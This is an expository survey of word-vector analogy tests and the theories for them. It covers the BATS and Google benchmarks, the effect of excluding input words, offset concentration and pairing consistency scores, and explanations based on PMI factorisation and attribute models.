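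Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflectional (*follow*, *followed*), ten derivational (*create*, *recreate*), ten encyclopedic (*Athens*, *Greece*) and ten lexicographic (*sofa*, *couch*). Combining each pair with every other pair in its relation gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions per relation, or 98,000 in all. For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walks*. When a question has several correct answers, BATS accepts any of them, so both *mammal* and *canine* count for *dog*.

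The same GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google questions scored only 28.5% on the BATS ones. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors made directly from co-occurrence counts, which did well and badly on the same relations. One version with 1,000 numbers per word scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals and 61% on comparatives. It scored 25% on male and female words, the relation in the famous example, 16% on exact synonyms, 2% on animals and their young, and 0% on animals and their shelters. A typical wrong answer was another grammatical form of an input word, such as *potatoes* for "cherry is to red as potato is to what?"

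An average score over such different relations depends mostly on which relations the test set includes, so a claim that vectors "capture analogies" needs a separate score for each relation.

### What happens when the program may return input words

Schluter ran the standard test on the published GloVe vectors and then repeated it without step 4.

| Numbers per word | Google, input words excluded | Google, input words allowed | MSR, input words excluded | MSR, input words allowed |
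|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24% | 30.43% | 35.56% | 20.36% |
| 100 | 63.19% | 33.47% | 55.09% | 24.87% |
| 300 | 71.85% | 19.42% | 61.64% | 11.85% |

When the program may return any word, the 300-dimensional vectors lose nearly three quarters of their accuracy on the Google set. They go from the most accurate of the three under the usual rules, which exclude the input words, to the least accurate. When the program returned an input word on the Google set, 99% of the time that word was the expected answer's partner, as *king* is for *queen*.

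Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found the same with skip-gram vectors. The word closest to b − a + c was c in 93% of questions and b in 5%.

Schluter's explanation is that the words in a pair are often so close that b − a is nearly zero. The point b − a + c then stays near c, and once c is excluded as an answer, its nearest neighbour is chosen. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the closeness of paired words dominates the score, but they found that offsets are typically about as long as the word vectors themselves. Words can be close neighbours even when the offset between them is this long. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are exactly 1 apart, and 0.5 is a high similarity in a space where most words are nearly at right angles.

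A short calculation shows how similar the offsets have to be. For vectors of length 1, the program ranks each word x by x·b − x·a + x·c. Comparing this score for d and for c gives a condition that Fournier and colleagues also derive: the expected answer beats c only if

(b − a)·(d − c) > 1 − c·d.

The left side is large when the two offsets are long and point the same way. The right side equals half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition is therefore equivalent to the angle between them being less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5).

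Real offsets rarely agree that well. For inflectional relations in BATS, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation is about 0.3 in the Word2Vec vectors that Google trained on news text. This is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the program usually returns c. But unrelated offsets in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so 0.3 is far more than independent random directions would give. The drop in Schluter's table rules out nearly exact parallelograms for most questions, but it is consistent with a weaker common direction.

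### Baselines that ignore the offset

The standard score is easier to interpret alongside the score of a method that doesn't use the offset. Linzen proposed several such methods, including one that returns the nearest neighbour of c, ignoring a and b, and another that returns the word closest to b + c, ignoring a. All of them exclude the input words, as the standard test does. Linzen ran them on the Google set with three sets of skip-gram vectors, which differed mainly in how many words on each side counted as context during training.

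| Context words on each side | Standard test | Closest to b + c | Nearest neighbour of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

With five context words on each side, a method that doesn't use a or b gets 24% of the questions right, two fifths of the standard score. The vectors trained with two context words have the lowest standard score but gain the most from the offset, so they are the best evidence for it.

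For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was correct 70% of the time, and the full method added only about 10 points. Moving in the opposite direction, as in the wrong-way example with *king*, still scored 45%. The good accuracy on plurals therefore comes mostly from pairs like *banana* and *bananas* being close together. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so the offset must have contributed more there.

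Linzen also reversed each question. If *debug* to *debugging* is the same step as *scream* to *screaming*, the analogy should work equally well backwards. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, where the reversed question is unfair because a state has many cities and only one counts as right. The smaller set of capitals doesn't have this problem, but accuracy there still fell from 90% to 53%. Across relations, the changes closely followed those in the nearest-neighbour baseline (correlation 0.72), so much of the asymmetry comes from how many words lie close to c.

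Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also found that accuracy across BATS fell as the distance between the answer and its partner grew. In one example, they kept that distance fixed and changed only the offset. They asked for the partner of *marry* ten times, each time using a different pair of verbs to supply the "re-" offset. Only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. *Acquire* and *reacquire* led to *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* to *betrothed*, and six of the other pairs to *marries* or *marrying*. If "re-" had one constant offset, all ten pairs would have given the same answer.

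Part of this irregularity is noise from using a single pair. In *Word embeddings, analogies, and machine learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that averaging the offset over many pairs raised accuracy. Accuracy rose further, by up to 30% for some vectors and relations, when they also estimated whether each candidate belonged to the right class of words. Rogers and colleagues found that this combined method did about as well whether input words were allowed as answers or excluded. So the vectors can hold information about a relation that the offset from a single pair fails to recover.

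### Published examples of bias

Step 4 has also shaped the public debate about stereotypes in word vectors. The best-known example is the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues on removing gender bias, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot retested this and similar analogies on the Google News vectors, with and without the exclusion rule.

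| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The unbiased answer to the first question is presumably *doctor*, but the usual program cannot return it because it excludes input words. An answer of *nurse* or *homemaker* therefore doesn't show that the vectors rank it above the unbiased word. Getting *doctor* when input words are allowed doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased either, because the program then returns an input word for most questions of any kind. On the Google set, allowing input words reduced accuracy from 74% to 21%. We would therefore expect *doctor* whether or not the vectors carry a stereotype.

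Results also depend on the vocabulary size and on how close the two words must be. Bolukbasi and colleagues also used another method, which looks for pairs of nearby words whose offset points the same way as the one between *he* and *she* or *man* and *woman*. They kept only the 50,000 most frequent words. Using the same settings, Nissim and colleagues got *midwife* as the female counterpart of *doctor*. With 10,000 words they got *nurse*, and with 100,000 they got *gynecologist*, the 51,839th most frequent word. When they required the two words to be closer together, the smaller vocabularies gave *doctors*.

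Nissim and colleagues found a worse problem in a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked a question backwards. The program had paired *caucasian* with *criminal* and *black* with *police*, but they reported the opposite. In a later version, one of the words they reported as a biased answer ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the list. An example is very weak evidence if a writer can choose the question and then pick any answer from a list of thousands.

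Nissim and colleagues don't doubt that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods detect better. They object to using analogies as the evidence.

### Separating the relation from the two groups of words

These criticisms show that the standard score mixes agreement between offsets with closeness between the words in each pair. The offsets could still be related, so Fournier and colleagues measured them directly.

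Their simplest measure is the offset concentration score. Take all N pairs for one relation, compute each offset and scale it to length 1, giving o₁ to o_N. The score is the average cosine similarity between two different offsets:

OCS = Σ oᵢ·oⱼ / (N(N − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j.

The score for how parallel the offsets are is 1 if they are all parallel and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. But a positive score isn't enough to show that the offsets capture the relation between paired words. A gap between the cluster of countries and the cluster of capitals also raises the score, even if the pairs are wrong, as when France is matched with Beijing. The same gap produces parallel lines on PCA maps.

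The pairing consistency score (PCS) removes this effect by comparing the true pairs with shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues kept the first word of each pair in place and shuffled the second words at random so that none stayed with its true partner. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen similarity between two true offsets is higher than a randomly chosen similarity between two shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 1 if every true similarity is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference.

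For example, suppose three word pairs give similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 between their true offsets, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 between their shuffled offsets. The true similarity is higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, all except 0.2 against 0.3, so the score for this shuffle is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The averages for the Google News vectors on BATS are:

| Type of relation | Accuracy, input words excluded | Accuracy, input words allowed | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
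|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 69% | 10% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 16% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | 20% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations clearly pass. Their offsets are far from parallel, but they are much closer to parallel for true pairs than for shuffled ones. Derivational relations also pass, although they score lower than encyclopedic relations on the standard test.

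The encyclopedic relations, which include the capitals from the famous plot, do much worse than their reputation suggests. Most of their offset concentration remains after the pairs are shuffled (0.170 of 0.198), so it comes from the two groups of words rather than from how the words are paired. When Fournier and colleagues paired words from mismatched encyclopedic categories, the concentration was even higher, at 0.260. GloVe does somewhat better on the encyclopedic relations, with a pairing consistency of 0.623. These figures average ten relations as different as capitals and animal sounds, so a few may be much more regular than the rest.

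The encyclopedic relations are also the only ones whose accuracy doesn't fall when the program is allowed to return input words, probably because in some of them an input word is the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" The answer is "white", but the standard test excludes input words, so the program can't get it right.

A low score for synonyms is expected and is little evidence about the vectors. If *sofa* is a synonym of *couch*, then *couch* is a synonym of *sofa*, so a constant offset would have to equal its own opposite, and only zero does. For such relations, the right test is how close the vectors are to each other.

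The choice of measure also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge, has an accuracy of only 36% on the inflectional questions, compared with 69% for Word2Vec. But its pairing consistency is higher on these questions, at 0.924 compared with 0.851, and it leads on that measure for the other three types as well.

Pairing consistency has a limit that follows from simple algebra. The sum of all the offsets in a relation is the sum of the capitals minus the sum of the countries, however we pair them. The squared length of this sum is

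|Σ oᵢ|² = Σ |oᵢ|² + Σ oᵢ·oⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all i ≠ j and the offsets keep their original lengths. Shuffling can't change the left side. So the true offsets can have larger dot products with one another only if they are shorter, which means that *Paris* has to be closer to *France* than most other capitals are. With cosines in place of dot products, this holds only approximately, but it fits Fournier and colleagues' observation that relations with more similar partners also have higher pairing consistency.

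Once we know that countries and capitals form two groups, finding that their offsets are more parallel than chance is nearly the same as finding that countries are closer to their own capitals than chance would predict. *Paris* may be close to *France* just because newspapers mention them together. We can't use analogy scores to explain why co-occurrence should produce parallel offsets, because that takes a theory of the vectors.

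### Human judgements and the limits of the parallelogram

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram in 1973, before Word2Vec, as a model of how people complete analogies. It worked well for a small set of animal words. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) tested it on modern word vectors in *Parallelograms revisited*.

The researchers first asked people to complete analogies in their own words. In three experiments, the most common completion made up between 47% and 55% of the answers on average, which makes it doubtful that most questions about meaning have a single right answer. The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to b − a + c, and again by closeness to c alone. Among the human answers that the two methods ranked differently, using c alone ranked 54% higher than the other method did with Word2Vec, and 57% with GloVe. The two methods predicted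 the most common answer about equally well. People in a hurry may name something related to c, so these results are weak evidence about how people understand relations.

In a second experiment, participants therefore rated directly how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7, for about 6,200 comparisons. The cosine between offsets predicted the ratings best for relations like that of *farmer* to *tractor*. It failed to predict them for synonyms, for contrasts such as *old* and *young*, and for pairs in which a thing lacks a quality, such as *fire* and *cold*.

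A deeper objection applies to any fixed set of offsets. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's similarity ratings sometimes aren't. People gave an average rating of 4.76 when they saw the pair *angry* and *smile* before *exhausted* and *run*, but 2.36 when the order was reversed. In the first order, they may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, just as an exhausted person doesn't want to run. In the second, they may think that running causes exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger. Of 500 comparisons, 75 differed significantly between the two orders, while chance alone would produce about 25. Order therefore does affect some ratings, though most comparisons showed no detectable asymmetry.

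Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if x is near y and y is near z, x can't be very far from z. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) used 12 sets of three word pairs chosen to break this rule. For example, *nurse* is to *patient* as *mother* is to *baby*, and *mother* is to *baby* as *frog* is to *tadpole*, but *nurse* is not to *patient* as *frog* is to *tadpole*. People rated the two good analogies in each set 5.44 and 5.43 on average, and the bad one 2.99. The Word2Vec and GloVe scores for the three analogies did not differ significantly.

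We must convert the ratings into distances before we can call this a violation. Peterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Under this assumption, the lowest similarity must be at least the product of the other two to satisfy the inequality. The average ratings violate it, since the lowest similarity is 0.33 and the product is 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55. In their later analysis, Peterson and colleagues found a statistically reliable violation in 9 of the 12 sets.

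But the geometry restricts real offsets less than this suggests. If two of the cosines are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. If they are 0.3, as is typical of the more regular relations in BATS, the third can be as low as −0.82. It was therefore geometrically possible for the vectors to have separated *nurse* and *patient* from *frog* and *tadpole*.

These experiments show that one fixed offset per pair is a poor model of how people understand relations, because a pair such as *mother* and *baby* is related in several ways at once. They don't show that the vectors lack regular offsets for plurals or past tenses.

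### Looking for a subspace where offsets are parallel

A defender of the parallelogram can argue that *Paris* − *France* captures more than the capital relation, including differences related to fashion and tourism. The offsets might become parallel if we project the vectors onto a subspace that excludes these irrelevant differences.

The idea is reasonable, but a search for such a subspace will always succeed if there are few pairs. N pairs give N − 1 differences between the first offset and the others, and removing every direction those differences span makes all N offsets exactly equal. With 50 pairs and 300-number vectors, this still leaves a subspace of 251 dimensions. The same procedure works for random vectors, or for countries matched with the wrong capitals.

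The search for a common offset therefore has to use different pairs from the test. If the vectors are random, the offset of a new pair will be nearly at right angles to the common offset, even if the old pairs fit perfectly. Repeating the search on shuffled pairs shows how much of any success on new pairs comes from the two groups of words rather than from how the words are paired.

A milder version of this mistake is to average the offsets and then measure each one's cosine similarity to the average. Each offset is included in the average, so even unrelated offsets will show some agreement. The typical cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32, for ten unrelated offsets and about 0.14 for 50.

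### How to run the test today

The test starts with one relation and a rule for choosing its pairs, fixed before looking at any results. Fifty pairs, as in BATS, is a reasonable number. The relation should have a natural direction and preferably one partner per word. If several countries share a language, the list should include only one of them, because shuffling the partners can otherwise match a country with its own language by chance.

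The next step is to compare the average cosine between the true offsets with its value in 999 shuffles, as for a map but with the full vectors. For a single relation chosen in advance, the true average should exceed at least 950 of the shuffled averages, the usual 5% significance level. Someone who tests all 40 relations in BATS should expect two to pass by luck, and should require the true average to exceed all 999. The results should also include the offset concentration and pairing consistency, because even a tiny difference can be significant with enough pairs. A pairing consistency of 0.85 is strong by the standard of published results. At 0.55, a true similarity exceeds a shuffled one only 55% of the time, so the offsets barely reflect the relation.

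A claim that the offset can find missing words also needs a prediction test. The test is to average the offset over half of the pairs, add it to the first word of each remaining pair, and search the whole vocabulary for the second. Researchers should also run Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline on the same questions and report the accuracy of both methods with input words excluded and with them allowed. The margin over the baseline is the offset's contribution to the score. This margin can't replace the shuffles, because the average offset is the difference between the centres of the two groups and doesn't depend on how the words are paired.

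If a relation's offsets are more parallel than those of its shuffled pairs, they are more parallel than the two groups of words alone would produce. The claim that king − man + woman "equals" *queen* also requires the arithmetic to return *queen* when *king* is allowed as an answer. For vectors of length 1 and offsets of equal length, this requires the cosine between offsets to be above 0.5. The average for each of the four types of relation in BATS is well below that.

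## Why co-occurrence counts could produce linear structure

Some relations have offsets that are more parallel for true pairs than for shuffled ones, but we can't predict from that alone whether another relation will too. To do so, we need a theory of which property of a text produces parallel offsets. We could then also recognise a result that would count against the theory.

The leading explanation is that skip-gram's vectors approximately reproduce the logarithms of co-occurrence ratios, and that these logarithms add when words differ in independent ways.

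### What skip-gram's dot products approximate

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling would learn if the vectors could be as long as necessary. Take one word and one context word, and let x be the dot product of their vectors. Suppose the pair occurs A times in the text, and the program draws it B times as a random pair. Its total contribution to the training objective is

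A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x).

The slope of this expression is A(1 − σ(x)) − Bσ(x), which is zero when eˣ = A/B. The program draws k random words for every true pair, so B is k times the number of co-occurrences that chance would produce. The best dot product is therefore

x = log(A/B) = PMI − log k.

If a word pair occurs 800 times and we would expect 100 by chance, its PMI is log 8, or 2.08. With k = 5, the best dot product is 2.08 − log 5, or 0.47. Word2Vec raises word frequencies to the 3/4 power when it draws random words, which changes the chance estimate but not the argument.

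The table of these values for all pairs is the shifted PMI matrix. Skip-gram approximately factorises this matrix, meaning that it finds a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors whose product approximates the matrix.

The product would match exactly only if every dot product could take its best value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia text had 189,533 different words, far too many for vectors of a few hundred numbers to allow this. With k = 1, training ended 31.4% from the best possible value of the objective when each word's vector had 100 numbers, and 7.4% from it when each had 1,000. With k = 15, the gaps were 7.8% and 6.0%. Frequent pairs contribute more to the objective, so training fits them more closely than rare ones.

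### Two attributes, with numbers

The co-occurrence ratio of two words is the number of times they co-occur divided by the number expected by chance. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio. In a simple example, the ratio depends on whether the words match on two attributes, royalty and gender. Matching on royalty multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and differing multiplies it by 0.4. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. *King* and *queen* match on royalty but not on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28.

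| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing the row for *man* by the row for *woman* gives 1.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67. Dividing *king* by *queen* gives the same four numbers. If we take logarithms and then subtract the rows, both pairs therefore have the same offset, (0.41, −0.41, 0.41, −0.41). Subtracting the original ratios instead gives (0.64, −0.64, 0.16, −0.16) and (0.16, −0.16, 0.64, −0.64), which are 62 degrees apart.

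The same thing happens with any numbers, as long as the ratio is a product of one factor for royalty and one for gender. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. *King* and *queen* have the same royalty term for every context word, so subtracting their vectors cancels that term, along with the shift by log k, and leaves only the difference between their gender terms. *Man* − *woman* leaves the same difference.

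Two numbers per word are enough to store the whole table of logarithms, apart from a constant:

man (−0.83, −0.45), woman (−0.83, 0.45), king (0.83, −0.45), queen (0.83, 0.45).

For example, the dot product of *king* and *queen* is 0.49 and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.25. The difference, 0.24, is the same for every pair. The royal coordinate is larger because royalty affects co-occurrence more strongly. If each word had only one number, it would be best to keep that coordinate, and *man* and *woman* would then have the same value.

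### The attribute model and the four observations

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to any number d of yes-or-no attributes. Each combination of attribute values is one word, so there are 2ᵈ words. In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the ratio by 1 + s if the two words match on that attribute and by 1 − s if they differ. The strengths in the example are 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender.

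They built word vectors from the eigenvectors of such a table. An eigenvector gives each word a score, and multiplying it by the table changes only its scale. The scale factor is its eigenvalue, and eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table. Word vectors with K numbers per word use the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The model was meant to explain four observations about real word vectors, one of which is that analogies already appear in the top eigenvectors. In the model, if the attributes are all weak and similar in strength, the first eigenvector is constant and the next ones represent single attributes. Offsets built from these eigenvectors are parallel.

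Analogy accuracy also improves as the vectors gain coordinates, then levels off. Each added coordinate captures another pattern in the table and separates words that previously had the same vector, as the gender coordinate separates *man* from *woman*. When the table's entries are logarithms, no patterns remain once the vectors include all the attributes.

Taking logarithms improves analogies because the table of raw ratios also contains patterns for products of attributes. In the example, the pattern for royal × female gives *man* and *queen* a score of +1, and *woman* and *king* a score of −1. Vectors built from the raw ratios have coordinates of about ±0.77 for royalty, ±0.45 for gender and ±0.35 for the product. The four words form a rectangle on the first two coordinates, but adding the third makes the angle between *man* − *woman* and *king* − *queen* 76 degrees. When strengths are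 very unequal, a product can even rank above a real attribute. For example, two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, which ranks above an attribute with a strength of 0.1.

In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported that analogies survive even after the co-occurrences of related pairs, such as *king* and *queen*, are removed from the training text. In the four-word example, this would delete a quarter of each row. But with eight attributes there are 256 words, and each row loses only one of its 256 entries. *King* still co-occurs with all the other male words. Korchinski and colleagues showed that the important eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance caused by the removal grows at most with the square root of that number. So *Paris* and *France* are unlikely to fit the pattern only because newspapers mention them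 together.

The model doesn't need every combination of attributes to exist. One simulation with 12 attributes kept only a random 15% of the words, which removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

### Checks on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the 19,544 Google analogy questions. Logarithms of the ratios gave higher accuracy than the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the vectors gained dimensions. Setting the co-occurrences of a relation's own word pairs to zero barely reduced accuracy on that relation.

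The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so to handle pairs that never co-occur, they first added 0.01 to every ratio, which keeps the logarithm from falling below about −4.6. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found that this detail matters when they compared several ways of making vectors from 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Each method produced vectors of 200 numbers for 10,000 words.

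| How the vectors were made | Google analogies | Correlation with human similarity ratings (MEN test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Factorising a bounded version of PMI | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Factorising PMI with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Factorising plain PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Plain PMI does badly because its most extreme values come from word pairs that rarely co-occur, and these values dominate the error that an ordinary least-squares factorisation minimises. The bounded version replaces log r, where r is the co-occurrence ratio, with 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). For a ratio of 1.5 the two are nearly equal (0.41 and 0.40), but the bounded version never goes below −2. In the four-word table, the angle between the two offsets is 9 degrees with the bounded version, 0 with logarithms and 62 with raw ratios.

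Word2Vec therefore only roughly factorises PMI. The approximation is accurate for word pairs that co-occur about as often as expected by chance or more often, and inaccurate for pairs that almost never co-occur.

These checks use the standard analogy score, so their high percentages are weaker evidence for the model than they appear. In the model without noise, king − man + woman exactly equals *queen*. Real offsets have an average cosine of only about 0.3 even for inflectional relations, so real text follows the product rule loosely at best.

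### Where to expect parallel offsets

The theory predicts parallel offsets when the two words in each pair differ in one attribute, and that attribute has the same effect on which words appear nearby in every pair. Singular and plural nouns come close to meeting this condition, since *dogs* and *tables* both tend to appear near words such as *many* and *these*. Animals and their shelters don't, because a dog differs from a kennel in many ways that have little to do with how a bee differs from a hive. The scores on BATS fit this pattern, but they were published before the attribute model, so they don't test a new prediction.

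A better test uses the co-occurrence counts instead of the vectors. For each of thousands of context words, it computes the log ratio of the word's co-occurrence with *man* to its co-occurrence with *woman*, then does the same for *king* and *queen*. If the theory is right, the two lists of ratios must match, and match better than lists for mismatched pairs such as *king* and *actress*. If a relation had clearly parallel offsets but its lists didn't match, the theory would be wrong for that relation. Rare context words need to be left out, or their counts smoothed, because one chance co-occurrence can greatly change their log ratio.

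Not every regular relation should produce a constant offset between word vectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. They found that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them, and proved that this puts the months on a closed loop. In the two largest components, the loop is a circle with the months 30 degrees apart. The step from January to February therefore points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, and at right angles to the step from April to May. An analogy test based on a constant offset would score "next month" as a failure, even though the relation is regular.

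Removing every sentence in which two months appeared together also left the circle intact, provided that the vectors were moderately long. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, vary with the season, which keeps the months in order.

### How the structure forms during training

Karkada and colleagues' 2025 paper also describes how vectors acquire this structure. Word2Vec's equations are too hard to solve, so they replaced the training objective with a polynomial that is close to it when dot products are small. They also used a single vector for each word, whether it appeared as the middle word or as a neighbour. The simplified version scored 65.1% on the Google analogies, close to Word2Vec's 68.0%.

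The model's word vectors start near zero, and training adds the eigenvectors of the bounded PMI table one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The time needed to learn an eigenvector is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so one with a third of the eigenvalue takes about three times as long. On Wikipedia, the first three eigenvectors corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the top-ranked words had no obvious theme.

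The offsets for a relation usually depended on a handful of the top patterns, plus noise from many others. To measure the signal-to-noise ratio, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 pairs per relation, made a table of the dot products between their offsets, and divided the table's largest eigenvalue by the average of its non-zero eigenvalues. The ratio is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7 if 30 offsets have equal lengths and every two have a cosine of 0.3. It is just under 2 for 30 unrelated offsets in 200 dimensions.

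The ratio rose as the model learned more patterns, then fell as later patterns added mostly noise. Relations that reached a higher ratio also had higher analogy accuracy, but accuracy sometimes stayed high after the ratio had fallen, because longer vectors spread the words further apart and left fewer other words near the right answer. The ratio also needs a shuffled control, because a gap between countries and capitals can raise it by itself.

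Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a related problem for neural networks in general. Their network learns about red and blue squares and circles. They asked how parallel the offset from circle to square is for the two colours, and found that its cosine is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

where ν is the strength of the shape × colour pattern divided by the strength of the shape pattern. The formula applies to the royal and female example as well. With raw ratios, ν is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, so α is 0.25, which is the 76-degree angle found above. With logarithms there is no product pattern, so ν is 0 and α is 1. A cosine of 0.3, typical of inflectional relations, would correspond to ν = 0.54 if noise in the individual words played no part.

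At the end of training in a two-layer linear network, ν equals the square root of the product of its values in the inputs and the targets. The offsets therefore become perfectly parallel if either the inputs or the targets have no product pattern. During training, the cosine can rise and then fall. Greater depth made the offsets more parallel, and the two non-linear functions that Yang and colleagues studied made them less parallel.

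They also calculated how much imperfectly parallel offsets reduce a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects, and the average blue square and blue circle are 4 standard deviations apart along their own offset, with the same spread in every direction. The classifier gets about 2% of the blue objects wrong if α is 1, and about 27% wrong if α is 0.3.

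### A random walk through topics

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, by Arora, Li and colleagues, presents an older theory in which a topic vector drifts slowly through space as a text is written. At each step, the probability of a word is proportional to exp(c·v), where c is the current topic vector and v is the word's vector. Words with similar vectors are likely under the same topics, so they tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by the number of dimensions.

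This theory is most useful for explaining why analogies can work despite errors in the fitted vectors, which the simpler derivations ignore. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI, the average error in a dot product was 17%. Choosing the answer to an analogy involves six dot products, so the combined error could easily exceed the gap between the right answer and the runner-up. They showed that it usually doesn't because every context word supplies one noisy equation for the offset. Their vocabulary of 68,430 words gives 68,430 equations for the offset's 300 coordinates, so most of the noise averages out. According to their theorem, this reduces the relative error by a factor of about √(68,430/300), or 15.

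They tested whether each relation has a direction by finding the line that best fits all its offsets. The average cosine between an offset and this line was 0.51, compared with 0.035 for the second-best line. If offsets share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two of them should be about 0.51², or 0.26, which agrees well with the later measurements on BATS. But two separate groups of words would also produce a shared direction, so this test has the same weakness as the signal-to-noise ratio.

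Korchinski and colleagues object to the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread, because it implies that the PMI table's main eigenvalues are all about equal, whereas in real text they vary widely. Arora and colleagues also assumed that *king* and *queen* have roughly the same ratios as *man* and *woman*. The attribute model explains this shared signal, and Arora and colleagues' theory explains why noise doesn't hide it, so the two theories partly complement each other.

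### The paraphrase dispute

Allen and Hospedales (2019) proposed in *Analogies Explained* that analogies work because of paraphrases. One set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to occur around both. For the analogy "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*", the words around *king* and *woman* when they appear together should be the same as the words around *man* and *queen* when they appear together.

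*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proves that, for PMI vectors, *queen* equals *king* − *man* + *woman* plus some error terms. One term measures how far the pair *king* and *woman* is from being a paraphrase of the pair *queen* and *man*. The others measure how strongly the words within each pair depend on each other, and can cancel if the dependence is similar in both pairs. The equation is correct, but researchers dispute whether the paraphrase error is small in real text.

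Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the paraphrase theory on 100 million characters of Wikipedia with a five-word window. Only 16% of the pairs that the theory needs as paraphrases for the BATS analogy test ever appeared together in a window. Vectors trained on the same text with the same window size still did as well on BATS as expected.

For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how well they paraphrased the first pair of an analogy. If paraphrasing explained the analogies, the correct second pair should have been near the top, but its average rank was between about 730,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. The theory also assumes that word vectors are close to a linear function of PMI. This was only partly true, as vectors computed that way had an average correlation of 0.64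 with the real ones.

Counts of three words together are sparse in a text of this size. Fournier and Dunbar had to replace many zero probabilities with an arbitrary tiny number, so the exact ranks are unreliable. A larger text would fill in some of the gaps, but it couldn't explain why the vectors worked, because they were trained on the small one. The attribute model avoids this problem because it uses only counts of word pairs.

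### Does the training objective have to mention analogies?

Nothing in the training objective calls for analogies, as both Arora et al. and Karkada et al. point out. In criticizing analogy tests, Schluter argues that there is therefore no reason to expect analogies.

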